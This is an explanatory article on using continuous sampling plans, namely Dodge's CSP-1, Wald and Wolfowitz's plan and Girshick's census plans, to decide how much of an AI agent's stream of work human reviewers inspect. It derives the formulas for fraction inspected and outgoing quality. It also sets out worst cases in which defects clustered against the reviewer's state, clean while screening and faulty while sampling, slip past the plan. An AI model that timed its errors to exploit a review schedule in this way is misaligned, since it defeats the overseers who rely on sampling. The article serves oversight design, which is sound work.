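# Continuous sampling plans for reviewing the output of AI agents

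## Reviewing a stream of work without checking every item

A continuous sampling plan is a rule for deciding, item by item, how much of a stream of work to inspect. Harold Dodge, of the Bell Telephone system, published the first one in 1943 for use on production lines. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row (50, say) are free of defects, then checks only a random fraction (perhaps a tenth) until a defect turns up. Such plans belong to statistical quality control, the methods manufacturers use to limit defects when they can't inspect everything. People who hand work to AI agents face a similar shortage of inspectors, so these plans are an obvious candidate for reviewing that work, though it is less clear how well they fit.

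An AI agent combines an AI model with software tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and works towards a goal over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that users often state the goal in ordinary language. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent can delegate tasks to other agents and works with little or no human oversight.

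An agent stream is the sequence of completed tasks that one or more agents deliver. Stripe's *Minions* describes a large one, in which the payments company's own coding agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) each week, with no human-written code in them. People review these changes, and Stripe counts developer attention among its scarcest resources. Elsewhere, review has already fallen behind. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) used groups of agents for theoretical research and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could read. They estimate that a full review would take months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that people at the leading AI companies look at only a tiny share of what agents do. Adding agents makes the problem worse because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding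 Agents* (2026) points out, producing more patches does not increase the capacity to review them.

### Twenty defects in a thousand tasks

Suppose an agent completes 500 tasks a week and a reviewer has time to check 50 of them. To work out what her checking achieves, she first has to decide what to count.

A unit is whatever passes or fails inspection as a whole. In ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which preserves an older American military standard, a unit may be a single article, a pair, a length, an operation or a finished product. For an agent, it might be a whole pull request or each file within it. A pull request with five bad files counts as one failure if the unit is the request, and as five if the unit is the file. ASTM uses "defect" for any departure from the requirements and "defective" for a unit with at least one. Here, however,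 "defect" means a unit that fails inspection, no matter how many faults it contains.

The error rate, p, is the share of units that are defective before inspection. Inspection means comparing a unit with its requirements, for instance by reading a code change and running its tests. Correction means repairing or replacing a unit that fails. Developers who work with software agents do both after the agent has finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives verifying the output, adjusting it and prompting the agent again as typical examples.

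The agent completes 1,000 tasks in two weeks. Suppose 20 of them are defective, an error rate of 2%. If nobody reviews anything, all 20 are released. If the reviewer picks 100 tasks at random, she finds 2 of the defects on average, corrects them and releases the other 18. If she checks all 1,000, she releases no defects, but at her pace this takes 20 weeks, during which the agent completes 10,000 more tasks.

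The figure of 2 is an average. A random sample of 100 items contains none of the 20 defects about 12% of the time, and four or more about 13% of the time (own calculation; figures with this label come from no published source and should be recomputed before anyone relies on them). The same agent can therefore show no defects in one fortnight's sample and twice its true defect rate in the next.

Two standard measures apply to this example. The average fraction inspected (AFI) is the long-run share of all units that someone inspects, here 10%. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the long-run share of released units that are still defective after reviewers correct the defects they find, here 1.8%. A high AOQ therefore means poor work, despite the name.

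When the reviewer always checks a random tenth of the tasks, she removes a tenth of the defects, however many there are. If a change to the agent raised its error rate to 40%, she would still check 100 tasks out of 1,000 and release 360 defects. A fixed fraction gives no protection against deterioration, so she needs a rule that increases inspection when the work gets worse.

### Batches and streams

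The older rules of this kind work on batches, or "lots". An inspector draws a random sample from the lot, counts the defects and accepts or rejects the whole lot. A customer may return a rejected lot to the supplier. If inspection does no damage, a common alternative, described in NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, is to inspect every item in the lot and replace all the defectives. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, applies the method to administrative records. If a sample contains too many errors, staff may inspect every record from the same period and redo the faulty ones.

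The reviewer could treat each fortnight's 1,000 tasks as a batch and check 100 of them at random. If she finds at most 3 defects, she corrects them and releases the whole batch. Otherwise, she checks the remaining 900 tasks. The table gives the results for four batches (own calculation).

| Defects among 1,000 tasks | Chance that the batch passes | Tasks reviewed, on average | Defects released, on average |
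|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99% | 100 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 87% | 218 | 16.0 |
| 29 | 67% | 395 | 18.1 |
| 80 | 3% | 973 | 2.3 |

As more defects come in, the number released first rises and then falls, because a very bad batch nearly always fails and then gets a full review. The number released peaks at about 18 defects per 1,000. This peak is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), the highest AOQ that a plan allows over all constant error rates. The AOQL is useful because the reviewer can rely on it without knowing the agent's error rate, which is usually what she is least sure about.

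However, Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, named two drawbacks of inspecting in lots. First, goods do not always come in lots, and it is often desirable to sample them in sequence as they are made. Second, the method becomes expensive when quality is poor, because inspectors remove far more defects than the limit requires. In the last row of the table, for example, the method takes 973 reviews and releases 2 defects, although 18 were tolerable.

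Dividing an agent's stream of work into fortnights is arbitrary. If the reviewer samples at the end of each fortnight, a task the agent finished on the first Monday waits two weeks for release. If the agent goes wrong only in the last three days and this triggers a full review, the reviewer also has to check all the sound work before that.

Continuous sampling doesn't group work into batches. ASTM defines it as sampling in order of production, with a frequency that the inspector adjusts as results come in. Inspectors remove only the units they find defective, and the rest move on. When a reviewer finds a defect, she checks more of the tasks that follow but doesn't recall those already released, whereas in lot sampling a bad sample sends her back through the whole batch.

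Factories were the main users of continuous sampling plans, but the plans were also used early on for clerical work. Girshick, who had done research on such plans at the US Bureau of the Census, reported that the bureau was using one in 1948 to control errors in coding and card punching. Inspectors divided the flow of work into segments of equal size and checked one random item from each until they had found a set number of errors. If this took enough segments, they started sampling again. If it took too few, they checked a stretch of the following work in full before they went back to sampling. ASTM also includes "data or records" among the things its plans can cover.

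Gusev and Bernal Neira make a related but more limited proposal for AI agents, which they rightly call statistical quality control. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that reviewing agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. This audit only measures the quality of the output. In a continuous sampling plan, the results also determine how much of the next work people inspect, and the corrections count towards the quality that the plan guarantees.

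### Statistical control

The limit in the table holds whatever order the defects arrive in, because the reviewer draws her sample from the whole batch once it is complete. But in a stream, the inspector has to decide about each unit before seeing the later ones, and Dodge calculated his limit for a process in a state of statistical control. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this state as one in which every item has the same probability p of being defective, independently of all the others. Hryniewicz's survey of the plans, *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (2011), shows that the standard formulas for AFI and AOQ are based on this assumption.

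For the agent with the 2% error rate, statistical control would mean that every task has the same 2% chance of being defective, independent of the others. The 20 defects would then be scattered over the 1,000 tasks with no pattern, and finding one would give no information about the next task. Suppose instead that someone changes the agent's instructions and 20 tasks in a row fail. The share of defects over the fortnight is still 2%, but the defects are now clustered, and finding one makes it more likely that the next task is defective too. A reviewer who samples one task in ten might catch the run at its third task, at its fifteenth, or miss it altogether.

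### What the work has to be like

A continuous sampling plan requires units in sequence, a pass-or-fail verdict on each sampled unit, and correction of any defects found. Agent tasks don't automatically meet any of these requirements.

Items must have an order before anyone can count "50 in a row". ASTM asks inspectors to follow the order of production, partly because this makes the source of a problem easier to spot. Where two identical lines merge before inspection, it permits the plans only if the items are mixed thoroughly enough to space the defects at random. A company that runs dozens of agents in parallel would have to choose an order, such as completion time, and check whether the agents' outputs are mixed well enough to meet that condition.

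Inspectors must class each unit as either defective or nondefective, according to *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Labs paper. Reviewers of code or prose tend to think in degrees (it works, but it is clumsy), so they need to decide what counts as a defect before they see the results. ASTM makes this easier by sorting defects into critical, major and minor ones, which can have separate plans. It also lets the responsible authority require inspection of every unit for critical defects. That clause suits an agent that could delete customers' data, because a limit on the average share of such accidents would not be enough protection.

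Defective items must be corrected before release, or the AOQ will not describe the quality of the work released. ASTM's procedure removes a defective unit from the flow and, if the supplier repairs it, screens it again separately. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) notes that Dodge's plan suits only inspection that does not destroy the item. Reading an agent's work does not destroy it, but some tasks take effect as soon as the agent performs them. For example, a reviewer can correct an email while it is still a draft, but not after the agent has sent it.

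ASTM also has practical requirements. One that looks hard to meet is having enough people near the line to begin rapid inspection of every unit when the plan calls for it. The reviewer in the example can check 50 tasks a week, but under full inspection she would have 500 to check unless the agent slowed down to her pace.

### If the reviewer misses defects

Every figure given for a plan, here and later, assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect in the items she inspects and corrects it properly. In practice, people review less reliably than this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 participants worked with a programming agent that produced correct outputs, visible failures or silent defects. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. Better displays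 may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

In a fixed review, if the reviewer misses 3 in every 10 defects she inspects, checking all 1,000 tasks still releases 6 of the 20 defects. Checking a random tenth releases 18.6 on average, compared with 18 if she missed none (own calculation). In a continuous sampling plan, a missed defect is also recorded as a clean unit, so it helps to end full inspection early or fails to bring it back. Missed defects therefore make every figure for released work worse, while the lighter inspection that follows makes the agent look better. Wrongly rejecting a good task takes time but releases no defect.

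Quality engineers have long known that inspectors miss defects. ASTM provides for a "checking inspection", in which someone re-examines a sample of the units that the screening crew has passed, and *Development, evaluation, and selection of a dodge continuous sampling plan* covers cases where the correcting operation is imperfect. A company could measure its reviewers by rechecking a sample of the work they have passed. Until it does, it can only treat the calculated limits as best cases.

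### The guarantee in question

Even with perfect reviewers, a plan's guarantee depends on how defects arrive. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still guarantees a limit when the process is not in statistical control, but not the limit Dodge specified. There is good reason to doubt that a stream of agent work is in statistical control, because tasks differ in difficulty and agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake many times. Which of the plans' guarantees still hold when the units are agent tasks?

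## Dodge's plan of 1943

Harold Dodge worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories from 1917 to 1958. He and his colleagues there developed the basic concepts of acceptance sampling, including the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), according to the American Society for Quality's biography *Harold F. Dodge*. Their early methods dealt with batches, or lots. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) set out an economical way to judge separate lots submitted by a producer. Ready-made tables followed, and *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) credited them with important savings in the Bell System.

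A conveyor belt has no natural lots, so Dodge looked for a sampling rule that doesn't need them. He published it in September 1943 as "A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production". Mikami describes its aim as holding the percentage of defective units in accepted product to a prescribed low figure.

The rule also had to be easy to use. Dodge recalled, in a passage that ASQ reprints, that the shops objected promptly when his group asked them to compute standard deviations. The group switched to the range (the largest value minus the smallest), and then from samples of four to five, because dividing by five is easier. His plan for continuous production is even simpler for the inspector, who only has to count clean units and pick some at random. All the mathematics is done earlier, when someone chooses the plan's two numbers.

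### The two rules

Under the plan, known as CSP-1, the inspector first checks every unit in order of production until i units in a row are free of defects. She then checks only a fraction f of the units, picked so that the sample is unbiased. As soon as a sampled unit is defective, she goes back to checking every unit until i in a row are again free of defects. In both phases she corrects each defective unit she finds or replaces it with a good one. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994) describe the procedure this way in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* and note that i and f define it completely.

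Suppose the reviewer applies the plan, with i = 50 and f = 1/10, to the agent that completes 500 tasks a week. She finds a defect in task 31, corrects it, and starts counting again from task 32. Tasks 32 to 81 are all clean, so from task 82 she checks about one task in ten. She samples task 240 and finds a defect, so she corrects it and goes back to checking every task from 241 onwards. Any defects in the tasks she skipped between 82 and 239 have already been released.

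A defect resets the count of clean units to zero, whether it comes after 3 clean units or after 49. The inspector also returns to screening after a single defect in the sampling phase, however long that phase has lasted. This strictness keeps the rules short but makes the workload fluctuate, a problem later designers tried to fix.

Hryniewicz lists three ways to draw the sample. With f = 1/10, they are:

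- to inspect each unit with probability 1/10, independently of the others (probability sampling);
- to inspect every tenth unit (systematic sampling);
- to inspect one unit at random from each block of ten (which he calls random sampling).

If the process is in statistical control, the choice of sampling method hardly affects the averages, but it does affect how evenly the reviewer's checks are spread. With probability sampling, her workload varies by chance, and the probability that she skips every task in a given run of 30 is about 4%. With blocks, she checks exactly 10 tasks in every 100 and never skips more than 18 in a row (own calculation). Checking every tenth task is the simplest method, but it is risky if the work follows a regular pattern. If every tenth task were a database update, for example, she would check either all the updates or none of them.

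### How much the inspector checks

The plan alternates between screening and sampling, and a cycle is one screening phase plus the sampling phase after it. The average fraction inspected depends on the average length of each phase, which Dodge calculated for a process in statistical control.

Screening lasts until i clean units come in a row. Let uₖ be the average number of units it takes to get k in a row. The inspector first needs k − 1 in a row, which takes uₖ₋₁ units on average, and then checks one more. With probability q = 1 − p that unit is clean and she has her k. With probability p it is defective and she has to start again, which takes another uₖ units on average. Therefore

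uₖ = uₖ₋₁ + 1 + p·uₖ, which gives uₖ = (uₖ₋₁ + 1)/q.

Starting from u₀ = 0, this gives 1/q for one clean unit, 1/q + 1/q² for two in a row, and so on. For i in a row, the terms form a geometric series, and the expected length of screening is

u = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁱ = (1 − qⁱ)/(p·qⁱ).

The quantity qⁱ is the chance that i given units are all clean. With i = 50 and an error rate of 2%, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The reviewer then checks an average of u ≈ 87 tasks to get 50 clean ones in a row.

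The sampling phase is easier to calculate. It ends at the first unit that is both in the sample and defective. Each unit has a chance f·p of being both, so the expected length is

v = 1/(f·p).

At a 2% error rate, that is 500 tasks. The inspector checks a fraction f of them, or f·v = 1/p = 50 tasks. This number doesn't depend on f, because she has to check 1/p tasks on average to find a defect, however far apart the checked tasks are.

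Over a whole cycle, u + v units pass and she checks u + f·v of them. Adding the expressions above gives u + f·v = 1/(p·qⁱ), and dividing by u + v gives Dodge's formula for the average fraction inspected:

AFI = (u + f·v)/(u + v) = f/(f + (1 − f)·qⁱ).

At 2%, the reviewer checks about 137 tasks out of 587 in a cycle, or 23.4%.

If the agent makes no errors, qⁱ is 1 and the AFI is f. If it makes many errors, qⁱ is close to 0 and the AFI approaches 1, because the reviewer almost never sees 50 clean tasks in a row.

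### Why the released error rate has a peak

The inspector corrects every defect among the units she checks. Among those she skips, the error rate is still p, because in a process under statistical control her decision to skip a unit has nothing to do with whether it is defective. The average outgoing quality is therefore

AOQ = p·(1 − AFI) = (1 − f)·p·qⁱ/(f + (1 − f)·qⁱ).

As in the batch plan, the AOQ first rises with p, peaks at the AOQL, and then falls because the inspector skips fewer units as more are defective.

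There is another way to see this, which I find easier to remember as a count of defects per cycle.

 During the sampling phase, the inspector catches each defective unit with probability f, and the phase ends with the first one she catches. On average (1 − f)/f defects get past her before that. With f = 1/10 this is 9, whatever the error rate. No defects go out during screening, so every cycle releases 9 defects on average, and

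AOQ = 9/(u + v).

Hryniewicz gives the same ratio, from Yang's 1983 analysis. By this ratio, the AOQ is highest when the average cycle is shortest. A low error rate lengthens the sampling phase and a high one lengthens screening, so a cycle averages 1,065 tasks at a 1% error rate and 2,030 at 10%. The shortest average cycle is about 417 tasks, at an error rate of about 4.1%, which gives the running plan an AOQL of 9/417, or 2.16% (own calculation).

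Calculus gives the position of the peak for any plan. Setting the derivative of the AOQ to zero shows that, at the worst error rate p₁, the AFI equals (1 − p₁)/(i·p₁). Putting this into AOQ = p·(1 − AFI) gives AOQL = p₁ − (1 − p₁)/i, and solving for p₁ gives the relation that Dodge published:

p₁ = (1 + i·AOQL)/(i + 1).

For the running plan, p₁ = (1 + 50 × 0.02157)/51, or 4.08%. There is no closed formula for the AOQL in terms of i and f, so people who want it have to search numerically or use a chart. In the other direction the calculation is direct. For a chosen AOQL and i, the relation above gives p₁, and the sampling fraction follows:

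f = (1 − p₁)ⁱ⁺¹/(i·AOQL + (1 − p₁)ⁱ⁺¹).

These formulas assume that the inspector replaces each defective unit with a good one. If she only removes it, fewer good units go out and the remaining defects make up a slightly larger share. Hryniewicz corrects for this by using i − 1 instead of i in the AFI. For the running plan, this raises the AOQL from 2.16% to 2.20% (own calculation), so it makes little difference whether the reviewer has a failed task redone or drops it.

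### The running plan in numbers

The table shows how the plan with i = 50 and f = 1/10 performs at eight constant error rates, for a reviewer who recognises every defect (own calculation).

| Error rate p | Chance that 50 given tasks are all clean | Average screening length u | Average sampling length v | AFI | AOQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 57 | 2,000 | 12.5% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 61% | 65 | 1,000 | 15.5% | 0.84% |
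| 2% | 36% | 87 | 500 | 23.4% | 1.53% |
| 3% | 22% | 120 | 333 | 33.8% | 1.99% |
| 4.1% | 12% | 173 | 244 | 47.4% | 2.16% |
| 5% | 8% | 240 | 200 | 59.1% | 2.05% |
| 7% | 3% | 524 | 143 | 80.7% | 1.35% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1,930 | 100 | 95.6% | 0.44% |

Two agents with error rates of 0.5% and 10% end up with the same error rate in their released work, 0.44%. But the reviewer checks an eighth of the first agent's work and nearly all of the second's. A manager who looks only at errors in released work can't tell the two agents apart, so the fraction inspected is also worth recording.

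The plan saves a lot of work only when p is low compared with 1/i, which here is 2%. This is because qⁱ is roughly e^(−i·p), so the AFI depends mainly on the product of i and p. The reviewer skips about 84% of the tasks when p is half of 1/i, 77% when p equals 1/i, a little over half when p is twice 1/i, and only 4% when p is five times 1/i.

The reviewer in the example can check 50 of the agent's 500 weekly tasks, which is too few even at low error rates. The AFI is never below f, so a plan with f = 1/10 fits her capacity only if the agent makes no errors. She would need to check a long-run average of 78 tasks a week at an error rate of 1%, 117 at 2%, and 295 at 5%. The number varies widely from week to week. At 5%, the length of screening has a mean of 240 tasks and a standard deviation of about 200 (own calculation).

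The batch plan from the earlier example sampled 100 of every 1,000 tasks. With 20 defects per 1,000 tasks, it took 218 reviews and released 16.0 defects, while the continuous plan takes 234 reviews and releases 15.3. At 80 per 1,000, the batch plan took 973 reviews and released 2.3 defects, while the continuous plan takes 878 and releases 9.8 (own calculation). The continuous plan therefore doesn't clearly save reviews. Its advantage is that tasks don't have to wait for the end of a batch.

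When the error rate is constant and defects are independent, no plan can find more defects per review than another. Girshick used the relation AFI = 1 − AOQ/p to get the fraction inspected for his own plans, and it applies equally to Dodge's. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who always checked a random 23.4% of the tasks would release the same 1.53% defects as one who followed CSP-1. Under statistical control, a defect doesn't make the next task more likely to be defective, so returning to screening doesn't direct her attention to worse work. The switching rules help her by adjusting the fraction inspected to an error rate she doesn't know. If the rate rose from 2% to 10%, checking a fixed 23.4% would release 7.7% defects, whereas CSP-1 would settle at 0.44%.

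### Choosing i and f

A company would normally start with the AOQL it is willing to accept. It then still has to choose i and f, because, as Dodge remarked, many pairs have the same AOQL. For an AOQL of 1%, the table in Shankar and Mohapatra ranges from i = 459 with f = 0.08% to i = 91 with f = 13.7%. With a higher clearance number, an inspector has to see a longer clean run before she switches to sampling, but she can then sample a smaller fraction.

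The table compares three plans with the running plan's AOQL of 2.16% (own calculation). If the error rate jumps to 20% during the sampling phase, the reviewer has a 95% chance of catching a defect within the number of tasks given in the last column.

| i | f | AFI at p = 1% | AFI at p = 5% | Tasks to notice a jump to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.5% | 33% | 58% | 53 |
| 50 | 10% | 16% | 59% | 149 |
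| 100 | 1.84% | 5% | 76% | 812 |

With i = 100, the reviewer could keep up with an agent whose error rate is 1%, because she would check only about 24 tasks a week on average. But if the agent suddenly got worse, more than a week and a half of bad work might go out before she noticed. If the error rate were 5%, screening would last for about 3,400 tasks on average, nearly seven weeks of the agent's output. With i = 25, she would notice trouble within about half a day of the agent's work, but she would have to check a third of the tasks even when the agent was doing well.

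Dodge's second criterion deals with this delay. Someone first names an error rate pᵣ that would be unacceptable, a number of units N, and a small probability α. If the error rate jumps to pᵣ during the sampling phase, the chance that the inspector finds no defect among the next N units must be at most α. Each unit has a chance f·pᵣ of being in the sample and defective, so the condition is

(1 − f·pᵣ)ᴺ ≤ α.

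This gives the lowest acceptable f, and the AOQL then determines i. Suppose the company wants a 95% chance of noticing a jump to 20% within 100 tasks, which is one working day for the agent. The condition becomes (1 − 0.2·f)¹⁰⁰ ≤ 0.05, so f must be at least 14.8%. A clearance number of 40 keeps the AOQL at about 2.15% (own calculation). Compared with the running plan, the reviewer checks a larger share of tasks in the sampling phase but reaches that phase sooner.

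The criterion concerns finding the first bad task and doesn't limit how many bad tasks have gone out by then. The average is (1 − f)/f, or about 6 for this plan and 53 for the plan with i = 100. A company may find that number easier to discuss than N and α, because it can ask what 6 or 53 bad tasks would cost.

Later statisticians proposed other second conditions. Shor and Pakhomov, whose 1973 work Hryniewicz describes, put a ceiling on the AFI when the incoming error rate equals the AOQL. Work with that error rate would be acceptable without inspection, so the ceiling limits unnecessary effort. The running plan's AFI at this rate is 25% (own calculation). Shankar and Mohapatra's method starts from the worst error rate that the plan has to deal with and chooses the i and f for which their measure of inspection per cycle peaks at that rate. They intend that rate to alert the producer to take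 corrective action. For an AOQL of 5% and a worst rate of 12%, the method gives i = 48 and f = 1.23%.

Another approach, credited to Ghosh (1988), is to minimise the AFI for a known error rate p. Girshick's relation implies that the AFI can't be lower than 1 − AOQL/p, since the AOQ can't exceed the AOQL. A plan reaches this minimum if its AOQ peaks at p. For an error rate of 3% and an AOQL of 2.16%, the minimum is 28%, and a plan with i = 115 and f = 1.2% reaches it. The running plan has an AFI of 34% (own calculation). The saving is modest and depends on knowing the error rate, which a company with a new agent doesn't know. Such a company has more reason to use Dodge's criterion, which only requires it to decide what error rate is unacceptable.

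### What 50 clean tasks prove

Seeing 50 clean tasks in a row may lead the reviewer to trust the agent more than the evidence justifies. An agent with an error rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of completing 50 given tasks without a defect, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. So if the first 50 tasks are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. That is well above the plan's AOQL and even above its worst error rate of 4.1%. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 2%, she would need 149 clean tasks in a row from the start, and 299 to show that it is below 1% (own calculation).

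Even the bound of 5.8% applies only if she fixed the 50 tasks in advance. In screening, she keeps checking until she finds 50 correct tasks in a row, and any agent that sometimes gets things right will eventually produce such a run. If the agent's error rate is 5%, she checks 240 tasks and finds 12 defects on average before screening ends. She would then estimate an error rate of about 5% from the full record, but would see no defects if she looked only at the last 50 tasks. She should therefore keep the whole record and not just the current count.

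The AOQL holds even if the agent hasn't proved itself. Dodge's calculation already includes the times when a mediocre agent gets through screening by luck, and the 9 defects that go out on average before the reviewer catches one. The end of screening only means that she may check less for now.

The sampling phase adds evidence slowly. To check another 50 tasks at one in ten, the reviewer has to wait for the agent to complete 500, which takes a week. If those 50 and the first 50 were all clean, the upper bound would fall to about 3% (own calculation). But she can combine the two sets only if the agent's error rate stayed constant, and the AOQL of 2.16% depends on the same assumption.

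## What the plan guarantees when quality is not stable, 1945 to 1965

Suppose the agent repeatedly gets 100 tasks right and then 10 wrong, perhaps because a tool it depends on fails at regular intervals. Its overall error rate is 9.1%. If defects occurred independently at that constant rate, the running plan (i = 50, f = 1/10) would release only 0.65% defects, because the reviewer would hardly ever leave screening. With the repeating pattern, the plan releases 5.3%, more than twice the AOQL of 2.16% (own calculation). The reviewer always returns to sampling during the 100 clean tasks, so about 6 of the next 10 bad tasks go out.

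As Hryniewicz explains, the statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz pointed out in 1945 that Dodge's plan, published two years earlier, does not guarantee its prescribed limit when quality varies over time. They proposed another plan, with a limit that holds however the quality varies.

### A limit that needs no stability

Girshick describes the simplest version of their plan. In the notation used here, the inspector works as follows:

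1. She divides the stream into groups of N units, and each group into n segments of 1/f units.
2. She draws one unit at random from each segment in turn, inspects it and corrects any defect.
3. If she finds c + 1 defects before the group ends, she inspects every unit in the remaining segments.
4. She starts the next group by sampling again, whatever happened in the last one.

Suppose the agent's tasks are split into groups of 1,250, each group has 125 segments of ten tasks, and c = 2. If the reviewer finds her third defect in segment 40, she checks all 850 tasks in segments 41 to 125 but doesn't go back to the first 40 segments.

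Girshick's proof of the limit is short. Suppose a segment of ten contains three defective tasks. The reviewer draws one of them with probability 3/10, so on average she finds 0.3 defects and releases 2.7, or nine times as many. The ratio is nine for any number of defects in the segment. Since her sampling never turns up more than three defects in a group, at most 9 × 3 = 27 go out per group on average, and 27 out of 1,250 is 2.16%. In general,

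limit = (1 − f)·(c + 1)/n.

The proof does not assume a constant error rate or independent defects. The only randomness it uses is the reviewer's random selection of items to inspect, which she controls.

I chose the numbers so that the limit equals the running plan's AOQL. The table compares the two plans at constant error rates (my calculation).

| Error rate p | AOQ, Dodge | AOQ, Wald and Wolfowitz | AFI, Dodge | AFI, Wald and Wolfowitz |
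|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84% | 0.87% | 16% | 13% |
| 2% | 1.53% | 1.51% | 23% | 25% |
| 5% | 2.05% | 2.12% | 59% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.44% | 2.16% | 96% | 78% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.16% | 100% | 98% |

Up to an error rate of about 5%, the two plans need similar amounts of work and release similar shares of defects, but only one of them keeps its limit when quality varies. When the agent is bad, a reviewer using Dodge's plan stays in full inspection and releases almost no defects. Under the other plan, she starts every group by sampling, so if the agent fails every task, she still releases 27 defects before she begins full inspection.

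Shahani proved in 1979 that the AOQ of this plan keeps rising until p = 1, and Hryniewicz concludes that the plan gives no protection against bad quality in the most unfavourable case. That seems a little harsh, since the limit still holds there, but a company whose agent has stopped working would probably want more than that from its reviewer. Read and Beattie had offered a remedy in 1961. In their version, when the inspector finds defect number c + 1, she goes back and screens the segments she has already sampled, then starts a new group. The AOQ then peaks and falls, as in Dodge's plan. However, Hryniewicz notes that it is not known how this version behaves under varying quality, so it may have lost the original's main advantage.

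### An average can hide a bad week

Wald and Wolfowitz illustrated their limit with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being from physics that sorts gas molecules one at a time. In a passage that Girshick quotes, they wrote that the demon could not push the average above the limit even if it moved into the production process. Girshick agreed but pointed out that the demon could still make the outgoing work "highly variable and spotty".

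Suppose two neighbouring segments are entirely defective and the rest of the group is clean. The reviewer finds two defects, never reaches her third, and releases the other 18 defective tasks almost in a row. The group's released error rate is 1.44%, well within the limit, but nearly a fifth of a day's output reaches its recipient almost entirely defective. Girshick also showed that, for a given average error rate, the plan releases the fewest defects when every segment has the same rate, so uneven quality lets more defects through even when the limit holds.

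Wald and Wolfowitz knew this. They also wanted a good plan to provide "local stability", according to *Multi-Level Continuous Sampling Plans* (Lieberman and Solomon, 1955). Under such a plan, inspectors would quickly detect when long runs of poor work became too frequent. Dodge had a similar idea, which he called protection against spotty quality.

Girshick's own plan, which the Census Bureau used for card punching, drops the fixed groups. Girshick (1954), *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, gives the numbers the bureau used. If inspectors reached 16 errors after 300 segments, for example, instead of the required 400, they checked the next 100 in full. With segments of 20 cards, the limit is 19/20 × 16/400, or 3.8%, whether or not the process is stable. The bureau expected error rates below 2% and set the limit well above that so inspectors wouldn't spend time on work that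 was already good enough.

This plan has the same weakness at high error rates, because its AOQ also rises to the limit. Girshick also warned that "the long run may be very long indeed" if the segments are large. At a 2% error rate, the inspectors needed 800 draws on average to find 16 errors, so 16,000 cards passed before each decision (own calculation). The agent in the example would take 32 weeks to produce that many tasks.

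In 1948 Girshick had also described a plan based on Wald's sequential test, which saves the most inspection when the process is stable. The reviewer keeps a running tally and starts full inspection only when the defects found exceed a fixed allowance plus a set share of all her checks. Each passed check therefore raises the number of defects allowed later. With an allowance of 3 and a share of 2.4%, which gives about the same limit as before, an agent that failed every task from the start would release 36 defects before full inspection began. If it had first passed 1,000 checks, it would release 252 (own calculation). Girshick did not recommend the plan where the quality of individual batches matters, and proposed a second boundary at which the tally restarts. Under Dodge's plan, a long clean record gives the agent no extra allowance.

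### The worst case for Dodge's plan

The limit that Lieberman proved in 1953 for Dodge's plan without statistical control is much higher than Dodge's own. The argument starts from the 9 defects that go out in an average cycle. That average stays the same if the error rate changes or the defects arrive in runs, as long as nobody can predict which tasks the reviewer will draw. The released error rate is therefore always

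AOQ = 9/(average number of tasks per cycle).

Varying quality can raise it only by shortening the cycles. The shortest possible screening phase has 50 tasks, all clean, because any defect there prolongs it. The shortest sampling phase has 10 tasks on average, all defective, because she has to pass 10 defective tasks on average to find one. In the worst case, then, the agent makes no mistakes during screening and nothing but mistakes during sampling. The average cycle has 60 tasks and the released error rate is 9/60 = 15%. For any i and f, this unrestricted limit is

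UAOQL = (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i).

In this worst case the reviewer checks 51 of every 60 tasks, or 85%, and 15% of the released tasks are still defective. If she ignored the plan and checked a random 85% of the same tasks, only 2.5% would be defective (own calculation). The switching rules limit released defects when the error rate is high and steady, but here they result in nearly all her checks being on tasks without defects.

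A reviewer can also use the average cycle length to check whether the agent's defects arrive in the way Dodge assumed. Under statistical control, the running plan's cycles average at least 417 tasks, whatever the error rate. If they average 200 tasks over a long period, the assumption does not hold, and about 4.5% of the released tasks are defective. A few short cycles are weak evidence, because cycle lengths vary a great deal by chance.

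With f = 1/10, she could lower the unrestricted limit to 2.16% by raising the clearance number i to about 407. But she would then check 87% of the tasks even if the agent had a steady error rate of 1%, compared with 13% under the Wald and Wolfowitz plan (own calculation). A company that needs a limit that holds for any pattern of defects would therefore have to do much more checking under Dodge's plan.

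### What the demon must not know

White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class of Continuous Sampling Inspection Plans*, treated the worst case as a decision problem in which an adversary, called Nature, chooses whether each unit is good or defective based on the plan's current state. The plan in our running example has 51 states, one for sampling and 50 for screening with between 0 and 49 clean tasks counted. White used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the choices that release the most defects. These can be found by hand for Dodge's first plan, but White's method also works for plans with many more rules. Sakamoto and Kurano later added the costs of inspection and of released defects to models of this kind.

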